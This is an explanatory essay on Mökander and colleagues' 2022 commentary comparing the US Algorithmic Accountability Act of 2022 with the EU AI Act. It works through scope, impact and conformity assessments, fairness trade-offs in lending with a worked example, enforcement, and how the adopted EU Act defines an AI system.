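# Mökander, Juneja, Watson and Floridi on the US Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU AI Act

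## The commentary and the two texts it compares

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 was a US bill that would have made large companies study the effects of the software they use to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It never became law. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems sold or used in the EU. In *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) compared the two while both were still drafts and asked what US and EU lawmakers could learn from each other's text.

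Mökander, Juneja, Watson and Floridi base their eight-page commentary on a reading of the two drafts and on other scholars' findings, with no data or experiments of their own. The journal *Minds and Machines* published it online on 18 August 2022 and later included it in volume 32, on pages 751 to 758. Mökander posted a preprint to arXiv, an open repository of research papers, only on 7 July 2024. The commentary discusses the 2021 proposal for the EU Act throughout, though someone who finds the preprint first could easily think it is about the adopted Act.

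Jakob Mökander, the main author, studies AI auditing and was then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. He later took the same approach to chatbots and their underlying models in *Auditing large language models* (2023), co-written with Floridi and others. Prathm Juneja worked at the same institute, and David Watson was in the Department of Statistical Science at University College London. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information with posts at Oxford and Bologna, returned to the theme in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023). He had also sat on the independent expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018, and the Commission built on that group's ethics guidelines when it prepared the AI Act.

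The commentary builds on two earlier papers. Mökander and Floridi (2022) discussed the promise and difficulties of the US bill in *From algorithmic accountability to digital governance*, a two-page article published that June in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the longer paper, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Maria Axente, Federico Casolari and Floridi (2021) interpreted the European Commission's proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although the word seldom appears in it. By auditing they meant any structured process for checking whether a person, an organisation or a technical system behaves as the relevant rules and principles require. They thought the proposal was a good starting point and listed seven places where it needed amendment or clarification. Above all, they wanted the Commission to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria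 and to put stronger safeguards around companies' checks on themselves.

### The two drafts in 2022

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the US bill on 3 February 2022, as S. 3572 in the Senate and H.R. 6580 in the House. It reworked a 2019 bill of the same name, expanding it from 15 pages to about 50. According to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke in *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), the sponsors had talked to dozens of experts and advocacy groups since the 2019 bill and had clarified which algorithms and companies the new one would cover. In the same announcement, Wyden argued that refusing to rent someone a house because of their skin colour is plainly illegal, and that using a flawed algorithm with a discriminatory result is just as bad.

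Mökander and colleagues wrote that the bill had yet to win support in the Senate or the House. They can only have meant that neither chamber had passed it, because it had sponsors in both. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists ten for the Senate version and LegiScan's *US HB6580* (2022) lists forty for the House version, all of them Democrats. Both versions went to committee within a day or so of being introduced.

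The European proposal had far more political backing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws, announced it on 21 April 2021 in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised such legislation in her political programme for 2019 to 2024. The European Council, where the heads of government meet, had been calling for action on AI since 2017, and the European Parliament had attached a draft law to one of its resolutions in October 2020. The Commission describes this background in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), reproduced by EU Monitor. The proposal was still some way from becoming law, and Mökander and colleagues expected it to change before it was adopted.

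Mökander and colleagues describe the EU proposal as long and in places opaque, with detailed provisions on enforcement. The US bill is more general. It defines its terms and sets out what companies must do, but leaves much of the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which would write and enforce the rules.

### The basic terms

A loan application can illustrate almost all of the vocabulary. Suppose that a large online lender runs a program that turns each applicant's income and repayment record into a score, and that a loan officer looks at the score before saying yes or no. (The lender in this example is not a bank, because the bill reaches only businesses within the FTC's jurisdiction and US law leaves banks to other regulators.)

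The scoring program is an *automated decision system* under the US bill. According to the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a plain-language summary from the office of Senator Baldwin, one of the co-sponsors, the term covers any system, software or process that relies on computation, "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Both a spreadsheet formula and a neural network would qualify. Web hosting and data storage would not, because they don't influence the outcome.

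Whether to grant the loan, and at what interest rate, is a *critical decision* because it has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to something important, or on its cost or terms. The bill lists education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing and legal services, and would let the FTC add comparable categories. The lender's whole procedure, from the application form through the score to the officer's signature, is an *augmented critical decision process* because it uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. The bill would apply to businesses it calls *covered entities*, which would include this lender if it is big enough.

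An *impact assessment* is the ongoing study of the system or the process and of its effects on consumers. The lender might test the score on old loans before launch and then keep checking who gets turned down. Among other things, the lender would look for *differential performance*, a difference in how well a system works, or in the results it gives, for different groups of people. An example is a score that predicts default well for applicants in their fifties and badly for applicants in their twenties.

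The European terms apply to the product more than to the decision. If the lender bought its program from a software firm that developed it and put it on the market under the firm's own name, the firm is the *provider*. The lender is the *user* in the Commission's original wording, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) sets out article by article, and the *deployer* in the adopted EU Act. The program is a *high-risk AI system*, one subject to the main duties because of its listed use or its role in a regulated product. Credit scoring is a listed use, and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device is an example of a role in a regulated product.

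Before selling the program, the software firm must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the program meets legal requirements, including those on risk management, testing and documentation. After the sale, the firm must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means tracking how the program performs in use. The firm would then learn, for instance, if the score had become less accurate after a recession.

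### The argument

Mökander and colleagues begin with what the drafts have in common. They read neither as aiming to prohibit or limit automated decision systems, although the 2021 paper on auditing had recorded that the EU proposal would ban a few uses, including general-purpose social scoring. Both drafts would have companies check a system before use and again afterwards. Mökander and colleagues welcome this because such systems can change their internal logic over time, so a single check at the start would go out of date. They grant that an assessment can miss particular harms or become box-ticking. But they think an assessment backed by strong institutions still leaves a written record and prompts people inside the company to think about the ethics of what they are building.

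They then prefer the US bill on three points.

- **It speaks of automated decision systems.** The EU proposal speaks of "AI systems", which obliges lawmakers to settle what AI is. Real decision software often mixes machine learning with hand-written rules, and automation is a matter of degree. A term that does not depend on any one technology should also age better, and it keeps debates about machine intelligence or consciousness out of the law. The authors recommend that a revised EU Act adopt the American term.
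- **It picks out critical decisions.** Ethical trouble can come from the setting in which people use a system as well as from the system itself. The authors therefore find it more sensible to ask which decisions need public oversight than to ask which AI systems are high-risk.
- **It compares a new system with the process it replaces.** A company would have to describe its existing way of deciding and explain what it hopes to gain from automation. Software can discriminate and invade privacy, but human judges have biases too and vary with circumstances. The comparison gives companies and courts something to measure the software against other than perfection.

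On three other points they find the bill wanting, and think it could learn from the EU proposal.

- **It covers only large companies.** Government agencies also make critical decisions with software. The authors' example is a tool that helps local authorities choose which families to investigate over child welfare. They also suspect that a large company could escape the rules by contracting its decisions out to a small one. They prefer the EU's approach of setting consistent requirements and helping smaller firms with the cost of meeting them.
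- **Its fairness aim is unclear.** In the authors' reading the bill seeks both equal treatment of individuals and equal outcomes for groups, which they call hardly achievable. It would require companies to evaluate differential performance without making clear what "performance" means. A lender could report that it approves the same share of applicants from every group and keep quiet about giving some groups smaller loans.
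- **It is vague.** The bill leaves the FTC to determine what companies must submit after an assessment. The authors accept delegation of that kind as normal in American law. Their complaint is about loose wording that the bill does not hand to the FTC to settle, such as a duty to consult affected groups only "to the extent possible".

The fairness objection is the most technical of the six. In lending, individual fairness means treating similar applicants similarly, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants in every group, and equality of opportunity means approving the same share of those in each group who would repay. Mökander and colleagues, citing work by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, argue that these definitions are incompatible in all but trivial cases, so a law that requires fairness in general leaves the company to choose a definition. They also see practical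 ways to avoid the duty. The bill requires a comparison only between groups on which the company has information, and a company could stop collecting it. Other researchers have built algorithms that discriminate by design and still pass standard fairness audits. Mökander and colleagues also find the bill unclear on how much weight differential performance should carry against accuracy, efficiency or privacy.

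### From accountability to digital governance

Mökander and colleagues judge the US bill favourably overall, calling it pragmatic, well framed and reliant on established means of enforcement. They also call the American effort too modest, for reasons beyond the six points. One is that automated decisions affect people as citizens and not only as consumers. The EU proposal was also part of a long programme of digital law-making, while the US bill stood more or less alone, and they doubted that it would pass. They thought the EU Act might produce another "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for multinational companies following EU rules everywhere because one set of practices is easier to run than several. Companies had done this with the EU's data protection law. The authors regretted that no comparable "Washington effect" seemed likely.

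They argue that the rules in both texts rest on questions about which decisions a society should treat as critical and what outcomes it wants from them. Lawmakers would have to work out which criteria and kinds of evidence are legitimate for which decisions, in government as well as in business. An impact assessment could establish that the lender's score predicts default accurately, and equally well for every group. It could not establish whether a lender ought to be allowed to count an applicant's postcode or the debts of the applicant's relatives. People have to decide which grounds for refusing a loan are acceptable, and they might decide differently for a hospital bed or a school place.

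This is the step from "algorithmic accountability" to "digital governance", a phrase Mökander and Floridi had already used in the title of their June paper. In the minimal sense, accountability means that a company examines its system and reports what it found. Under digital governance, as Mökander and colleagues use the term, public institutions would also shape what such systems are for, and would give organisations a framework for making justifiable trade-offs that are legal and commercially viable. Mökander and colleagues say this requires a positive vision of what future societies should be, but they do not supply one or specify which institution should draw up the criteria.

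## The US bill: who must assess what, and who enforces it

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required a large lender to assess how it makes lending decisions, try to fix any harm it found and send part of the record to the FTC. The bill would not have told the lender whom to lend to. The online lender in the earlier example, whose program scores applicants and whose loan officer makes the final decision, would be large enough to fall under the bill if it took in $80 million a year.

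### From assessment to public record

Section 4(a)(1) requires a company that introduces a new augmented critical decision process to evaluate how it made the same decision before. Before launch, the lender would write down how its officers used to judge applications, what had gone wrong and why it wanted a score. It would then test the score. After launch, it would compare the results on real applicants with the results in testing, or explain why it could not. The bill requires a company to assess its decision process both before and after deployment. This is stricter than the description by Mökander and colleagues, who say the bill requires assessment of systems before deployment and of decision processes afterwards.

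According to the summary from the Office of Senator Baldwin, Section 4 would also require the lender to document its data, test for privacy risks, train the relevant staff and consider whether to rule out some uses of the score. The lender would have to examine how far an applicant can contest, correct or appeal a decision, or opt out of the scoring. During the assessment, it would consult its employees and independent outsiders, such as technology experts and advocates for affected groups. If it found that the score was likely to cause applicants material harm, for example because people who had recently moved house received lower scores, it would have to try to remove or reduce the harm.

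The lender would have to keep the full assessment for three years after retiring the system (not five, as the sponsors' summary states). It would send only a shorter summary report to the FTC, before launch and then every year. The FTC would use these reports to build a public repository showing where each system's data came from, some high-level performance figures and any way to contest a decision. It would also publish an annual report on trends. In *Obligations to assess*, an analysis of four proposed or enacted laws, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) regard the public reporting as a clear advance on the 2019 bill, which had left publication to the companies.

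### The old process as a yardstick

Mökander and colleagues value the comparison with the old process because human judgment errs too. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst wrote in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that nobody could yet predict in detail whether a particular AI system would be more or less biased than humans, and that the answer might differ between policing, employment and credit. The lender would therefore have to measure whether its system is more or less biased than the old process.

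The bill's wording is stronger than the paraphrase Mökander and colleagues put in quotation marks. It calls for "a description of the baseline process being enhanced or replaced" and any known harms and failures of that process, so the lender would have to do more than note that officers used to read the files.

A baseline doesn't settle whether the new process is acceptable. Suppose the officers used to approve 70% of reliable applicants in each of two groups, and the score approves 85% in one group and 75% in the other. Both groups are better off, but a gap of ten percentage points has opened between them. The lender would have to record both facts, but the bill does not rank them. The lender also describes both the old process and the new one, and it probably has much better records of what its software did than of how its officers reasoned. A company that has used scores for ten years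 would often be comparing new software with old software.

### Companies assessing themselves

Mökander and colleagues cite Selbst for their view that assessments, despite the risk of box-ticking, leave a written record and prompt ethical thinking. Selbst's article supports the point about written records much better than the point about ethical thinking.

Selbst says impact assessments are meant to make the builders of a system think about harm early and to produce documents from which regulators and the public can learn. Selbst expects better design only from organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The documents are useful whatever a company's motives, because policymakers can learn from them even if compliance is patchy.

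Only the company knows its system well enough to assess it, so any such law leaves the company discretion. Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to discrimination law. Employers facing ambiguous duties set up offices, training courses and diversity posts. Managers then recast the legal goal in business terms, such as exposure to lawsuits. Judges eventually accepted the offices and courses as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace was no more equal. Our lender could likewise end up with a complete file for every model and no change in who gets a loan.

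The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 introduced impact assessments with ambitious goals for the environment, but the Supreme Court later held that its requirements were essentially procedural. Selbst thinks it safest to assume that a law on algorithmic assessments would also end up regulating procedure rather than results.

Companies may also measure the wrong things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the "impacts" in an assessment are constructs that people have to define, and that they can come to differ from the harms people experience. The lender might track its rejection rate precisely and never learn that rejected applicants were turning to loan sharks. The bill's main protection against this is outside consultation. But Oduro and colleagues point out that the company would control the whole process, and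 they advise companies to employ people who know how to work with the public.

### Large companies and their suppliers

Mökander and colleagues describe the bill as applying only to large companies, meaning those with more than $50 million in annual turnover, more than $250 million in equity value or data on more than a million users. These figures are right for companies that use an automated process to make critical decisions, and the 2023 version published by the U.S. Congress keeps the $50 million threshold. But they leave out the 2022 bill's much lower thresholds for suppliers. A company with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value is covered if it provides an automated decision system that it expects one of the larger companies to use for critical decisions. A company that met either set of thresholds in the previous three years is still covered.

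This answers much of their worry about contracting out. Suppose the lender buys its score from a software firm with $8 million in receipts. Both companies have duties, the lender because it uses the score to decide on loans and the software firm because it is a supplier. If the supplier takes in only $2 million and has little equity, the bill no longer covers it, but the lender must still assess the program, even though it did not build it. If the supplier refused to share details, the lender could record parts of the assessment as infeasible, which would make the assessment less thorough but would not remove the duty.

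The bill is less clear about a lender that hands over the entire decision, for example by sending each application to an independent firm that returns only a yes or a no. The bill defines "deploy" to include using a system or process, so a lender that acts on the answer is arguably still deploying one. The FTC could confirm this in its rules, but the bill does not say so outright, and Mökander and colleagues were right to call the point unclear. If the lender did fall outside the bill, the supplier threshold would not cover the firm either, because it applies only to suppliers with a customer that meets the large-company test.

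The same dependence leaves another gap that doesn't involve evasion. A software firm with $30 million in receipts could sell one score to two hundred small lenders. If none of the lenders is large enough to be covered, and the firm holds data on fewer than a million consumers, nobody has to assess the score, even though the lenders might use it to decide several hundred thousand applications.

### Government agencies

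The bill does not cover public bodies, because it applies only to persons, partnerships and corporations under the FTC's jurisdiction. Mökander and colleagues mention a child-welfare tool that helps pick families to investigate, and a mistake by that tool can be far more serious than a refused loan.

The bill would not cover such a tool even if its thresholds were lowered. The county that uses it is not a business, and the supplier threshold does not apply to a modest-sized firm that sells it only to counties, because none of the firm's customers is a large company. An investigation also does not fit well with the bill's critical decisions, which concern consumers' access to things like jobs, credit and housing. The FTC could add other services, programs or opportunities with comparable effects, but an investigation is hardly any of these.

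Little other information would be available. According to Selbst, private firms build almost all AI systems in secret, including those that governments use. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has become a much-studied case in child welfare because it was unusually open about its system.

Lawmakers have other ways to reach public agencies. Canada already required algorithmic impact assessments in government when Selbst wrote. Oduro and colleagues describe a California bill, AB 13, that would require companies bidding to supply decision systems to state agencies to submit an impact assessment with their bid. The bill had been stalled in the state Senate since August 2021. A federal law could use either method, but it would need an enforcer other than the FTC.

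### Fairness and the meaning of "performance"

Mökander and colleagues read the bill as seeking both equal treatment and equal outcomes, and quote in support Senator Hirono, a co-sponsor, who said that consumers "deserve fair and equitable treatment". But the bill itself requires "an evaluation of any differential performance" associated with race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics (Section 4(a)(4)(E)), without requiring anyone to eliminate the differences.

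If the evaluation reveals a likely harm, the lender must try to reduce it. But section 4(a)(9)(C) lets the lender leave a harm in place if it documents its reasons, including the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies doing so. One of the bill's examples is a zero-sum trade-off between consumers.

The complaint that "performance" has no definition is stronger. Suppose the lender in their example approves half the applicants in each group, but the average loan is $20,000 in one group and $12,000 in the other. If the lender measures performance by approval rates alone, it will find no difference between the groups.

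Section 4(a)(4)(A) would make it harder for the lender to hide that its metrics leave out loan size. The lender must describe what it regards as successful performance and which technical and business metrics it uses, so anyone reading that description would see the omission. The omission would also be hard to defend, because the bill's definition of a critical decision covers the terms of a financial service as well as access to it. But the lender still chooses the metrics, and the bill would not forbid a bad choice unless the FTC's rules prescribed specific metrics, as New York City later did for hiring software.

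Their objection that a company could stop collecting data on groups still holds, because the duty to compare covers only characteristics "for which the covered entity has information". Oduro and colleagues see a related danger in assessments generally, which is that people may have to gain recognition as a group before anyone measures harm to them.

Even an honest lender with complete data would have to choose between measures. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay. The lender approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, and borrowers in each group repay 80% of the approved loans.

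| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| Good payers approved | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| All applicants approved | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 80% | 80% |

Applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved in either group, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. But applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in group A. The overall approval rate is also higher in group A, at 50%, than in group B, where it is 20%, or two-fifths of group A's rate. Oduro and colleagues describe a rule of thumb in American discrimination law that treats a selection rate as suspect if it is below four-fifths of the favoured group's.

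The lender has not been careless. Let *b* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of good payers approved and *p* the share of approved loans repaid. The share of defaulters approved is then

*t* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *t* and *p* both at 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20 for group A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 for group B. If the lender keeps *t* and *p* equal across groups, different values of *b* must produce different approval rates for defaulters. The lender could approve 160 of group B's defaulters to match group A's 20%, but borrowers would then repay only half of group B's approved loans.

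Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, about 70% really do repay.
- **Balance among those who repay.** Their average score is the same in both groups.
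- **Balance among those who default.** Their average score is also the same in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the two groups have the same overall repayment rate. It can come close to meeting all three only when one of those exceptions nearly holds. This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics showed that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, which is a failure of balance. Its defenders replied that its scores were calibrated, and both claims could be true.

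Mökander and colleagues assert a looser incompatibility, between individual fairness, demographic parity and equality of opportunity. These are not the three conditions in the theorem, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly distinguish balance from statistical parity, which is another name for demographic parity. Two of these definitions, demographic parity and equality of opportunity, can hold together in the loan example. If the lender approved 160 good payers and 340 defaulters in group B, it would approve 80% of good payers and 50% of all applicants in both groups. But borrowers would repay only 32% of group B's approved loans, and the lender would have to treat similar applicants differently according to their group. The tension is therefore real, but the theorem does not establish the incompatibility as Mökander and colleagues state it.

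The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so the lender's old loan officers faced the same conflict, whether or not anyone had measured it. This is another reason to include the old process in the assessment.

### How vague the bill is

Mökander and colleagues' main example of loose wording is the duty to consult outsiders only "to the extent possible". They don't mention section 4(a)(12), which requires a company to record each part of the assessment that it found infeasible, and why. The company must include these gaps and reasons in its summary report to the FTC, so a lender that consulted nobody would have to disclose that. The Office of Senator Baldwin explains that impact assessment is a new practice without settled norms for what is "good enough", and that some steps are impossible for some companies.

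This is a useful check, but the bill does not define a good reason. Oduro and colleagues take the phrase to excuse only consultation that would be prohibitively difficult. A lender's lawyers would probably read it as excusing more. Consultation could also be thin even if companies don't try to evade it, because, as Selbst observes, they have little experience finding the communities their products affect, and community groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part.

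Section 5 of the bill lists eleven items for the reports, including the decision in question, the purpose of the system, its data sources, its performance, the people consulted, the harms found and the steps taken against them. Mökander and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the bill leaves the reports' contents to the FTC. The FTC could add to the list and would decide on the format. The bill leaves open how much detail each item needs, so a lender could cover "performance" in one page or a hundred.

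### Enforcement

The FTC would have had two years to write its rules, which would have taken effect two years after that. If Congress had passed the bill in August 2022, when the commentary appeared, companies might not have had to comply until August 2026. The FTC could have set different requirements for different kinds of decision, and would have had to review its rules every five years.

The bill would have given the FTC 75 new staff, with 50 experts in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 people in enforcement. The experts would have advised on technology across all of the FTC's work, not only on these assessments. Breaking the rules would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC already has powers to pursue. State attorneys general could also have sued on behalf of their residents after notifying the FTC. The bill would not have given a rejected applicant the right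 to sue under it.

Enforcers would have relied mainly on what companies chose to include in their summaries. Under section 4(c), companies would not have had to show their full assessments to the FTC or the public, although they could have published them. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, Senator Baldwin said it was long past time for the public and policymakers to "get a look under the hood". The public would have seen an entry in the repository, and the FTC would have received a summary report. The FTC could probably have demanded the underlying test results in an investigation, but it would first have needed a reason to open one.

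## The EU Act: scope, checks and what became of the advice

The US bill would have made an impact assessment the main duty of every company it covered. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) instead based duties on four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would have banned uses that posed an unacceptable risk and set detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems, companies would mainly have had to inform people, for example that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. For minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, companies could have signed up to voluntary codes of conduct.

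### The bans

Article 5 of the proposal, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, lists four prohibited practices:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in a way likely to harm them
- exploiting the vulnerability of a group, due to age or disability, with the same likely result
- scoring by public authorities of people's trustworthiness, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
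- live biometric identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack.

Mökander and colleagues write that neither text seeks to prohibit or limit the use of automated decision systems. But Article 5 of the EU proposal would have prohibited some uses, such as a city using one to move people down the housing queue because of their unpaid library fines. The high-risk rules would also have limited use, since a provider could not sell a system that failed them. The statement is true only in the weaker sense that neither text opposes automated decisions in general.

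The adopted EU Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies and bans several more practices, including emotion recognition at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026.

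### Critical decisions and high-risk systems

Mökander and colleagues think lawmakers should ask which decisions need public oversight, as the US bill does, and not which AI systems are high-risk. But apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the EU proposal classed a system as high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III, a list covering eight areas of life. It did not rank systems by their technology. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* says the classification depends on a system's specific purpose as well as its function. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, called the approach a hybrid of a broad definition of AI and defined use cases.

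The two lists overlap a good deal:

| Area | US bill: decisions about | 2021 proposal: high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Access, assessment, certification | Admission and assessment of students |
| Work | Hiring, pay, promotion and other terms | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring |
| Finance | Any financial service | Credit scoring |
| Utilities | Access to power, water, internet, transport and their cost | Safety of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and power supply |
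| Healthcare | Access, cost and terms | Dispatch of emergency services |
| Housing | Access, cost and terms | Not listed |
| Family planning | Adoption and reproductive services | Not listed |
| Law | Legal services, private arbitration and mediation | Help for judges in researching and applying the law |
| Public benefits | Not listed | Eligibility, reduction and recovery |
| Police, migration and borders | Not listed | Several uses, including risk assessments of individuals |
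| Biometrics | Not listed | Remote identification of people |

The US bill and the EU proposal cover much the same decisions about jobs, education and credit. Elsewhere, the US bill is broader in consumer markets. It covers a private landlord's tenant-screening program, for example, which would be high-risk under the proposal only if it amounted to credit scoring. The proposal is broader in the exercise of state power. It classes a program that assesses asylum seekers as high-risk, while the US bill doesn't cover such a program.

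The Commission also had less room than the FTC to extend its list. It could have added only uses that fell within the eight existing areas and were at least as risky as those already listed.

The US bill and the EU proposal also differ in how they treat a system's purpose, which supports Mökander and colleagues. Under the proposal, the provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions and sales material. But a lender might decide who gets a loan using a program sold to predict which customers will answer an advertisement. The US bill would apply because of how the lender uses the program. It was much less clear that the proposal would apply, because its rule on users who change a system's purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk. Article 25 of the adopted Act closes this gap by giving the lender the provider's duties if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk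 one.

The part of the scope argument that still holds concerns who triggers the rules. This is a smaller point than the contrast between "decisions" and "systems" suggests.

### Who checks what

Mökander and colleagues also say that the US bill's two rounds of assessment mirror the EU's conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. The timing is similar, with one check before use and another afterwards, but most of the rest is different.

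Under the proposal, the software firm that sells a credit score to the online lender would be the provider. It would have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It would also carry out the conformity assessment itself, as would providers for nearly all the listed uses. The firm would check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plan matched the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and register the system in a public database.

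Among the uses the proposal lists, only biometric systems might need assessment by an outside body, and providers that follow official technical standards could usually assess even these themselves. AI in a regulated product would go through whatever check the product already needs. The Commission explains in its memorandum that outside bodies would need time to build up capacity. It also reports that, of those who gave a view on enforcement in the public consultation, more than half wanted companies to assess their own risks first and authorities to enforce afterwards, and that business associations especially favoured this. Mökander and Floridi knew how much the proposal relied on self-assessment, since they had asked for stronger safeguards around it in their 2021 paper with Axente and Casolari.

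For an impact assessment under the US bill, the lender, as the company making the decisions, would have to study how its decision process affects the people who go through it. A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets a set of requirements. The provider must still consider some effects on people, since it has to assess foreseeable risks and look for bias in its data, but it does this for the intended use in general, often before it knows who the customers will be.

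The software firm might show that its score predicts default equally well for tenants and homeowners. One lender might then refuse applicants who score below 600, while another refuses those below 700 and turns away far more tenants. The firm's assessment does not have to show this difference, because each lender chooses its own cut-off. The EU proposal required the lender, as user, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious problems. It did not require the lender to find out who was being refused or, as the US bill did, to compare the score with the process it replaced.

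Post-market monitoring doesn't fill this gap, because it is meant to show the provider when the product needs correcting. A lender's harsh cut-off is not a fault in the software, so the provider might reasonably do nothing about it.

### Small firms and public bodies

Mökander and colleagues write that the EU places consistent requirements on all automated decision systems. They are right that company size mostly doesn't matter, but the requirements depend heavily on a system's risk class. The last of the Commission's policy options was mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk, but it chose requirements for high-risk systems only. Mökander and colleagues note elsewhere that only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment.

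A provider's size did matter in one case, credit scoring. Annex III of the proposal exempted small-scale providers that put a credit-scoring system into service for their own use, so a small lender that wrote its own scoring program would have escaped the high-risk rules. This exemption is close to the one that Mökander and colleagues criticise in the US bill. The adopted Act dropped the small-provider exemption and added one for detecting financial fraud.

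Article 55 of the proposal would have given small firms guidance, lower fees for conformity assessment, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. The lower fees would have helped only firms that need an outside assessor, and a firm selling a credit score does not need one. The adopted Act does more for such a firm because it lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. The 2026 amendment extended the form to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category. It also lets most small and medium-sized companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simpler way, an option previously open only to the smallest.

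Mökander and colleagues are right that the EU proposal reaches further than the US Act on public bodies, because its definitions of provider and user both include public authorities. But their own example, the tool for choosing child-welfare investigations, fits badly with Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. An investigation is not a benefit or service that a family is eligible for, and a child welfare agency is not normally a law enforcement authority. Unless a court read the list broadly, the tool would probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules in Europe too, and the adopted list has the same gap.

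### The advice to drop "AI system"

Mökander and colleagues recommended that a revised Act speak of automated decision systems. Lawmakers kept "AI system" and made it narrower.

The 2021 definition covered software developed with any technique listed in Annex I, which included machine learning, logic-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical methods. It therefore already largely covered the mixture of learned models and hand-written rules that Mökander and colleagues describe. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation had asked for a narrow and precise definition, and many governments thought this one too wide. In November 2021, nine months before the commentary appeared, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) narrowed it to exclude traditional software.

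The adopted Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, excludes systems that operate automatically by following rules defined solely by people.

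The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements and explain that an element may be present only while developers build a system or only once it is in use. Inference is the element that mainly separates AI from other software. The guidelines count both machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge as inference, but exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

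A benefits office might pay a housing supplement to anyone with an income below €1,400 a month, using a program that applies the rule exactly as officials wrote it. The program calculates monthly income by dividing the past year's earnings by twelve. If a seasonal worker earned €24,000 over the summer and nothing since, the program counts their income as €2,000 a month and refuses the supplement, even though they currently have no income.

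A program that a public office uses to decide who is eligible for benefits meets the US bill's definition of an automated decision system, because it serves as the basis for a decision, although the bill would not cover a public office. If people wrote all of the program's rules, it was still arguably a logic-based AI system under the EU's 2021 proposal, which listed deciding who is eligible for benefits as a high-risk use. Under the adopted Act, such a program is almost certainly not an AI system because it infers nothing, so the high-risk duties would not apply even if it wrongly refused many people.

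If the office replaced the old program with an expert system that encodes the benefits legislation as a set of statements and infers a recommendation from them in each case, the new system would probably count as AI, and so as potentially high-risk, even if it refused exactly the same people. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), such a system can be independent enough to meet the autonomy element even if staff type in every input.

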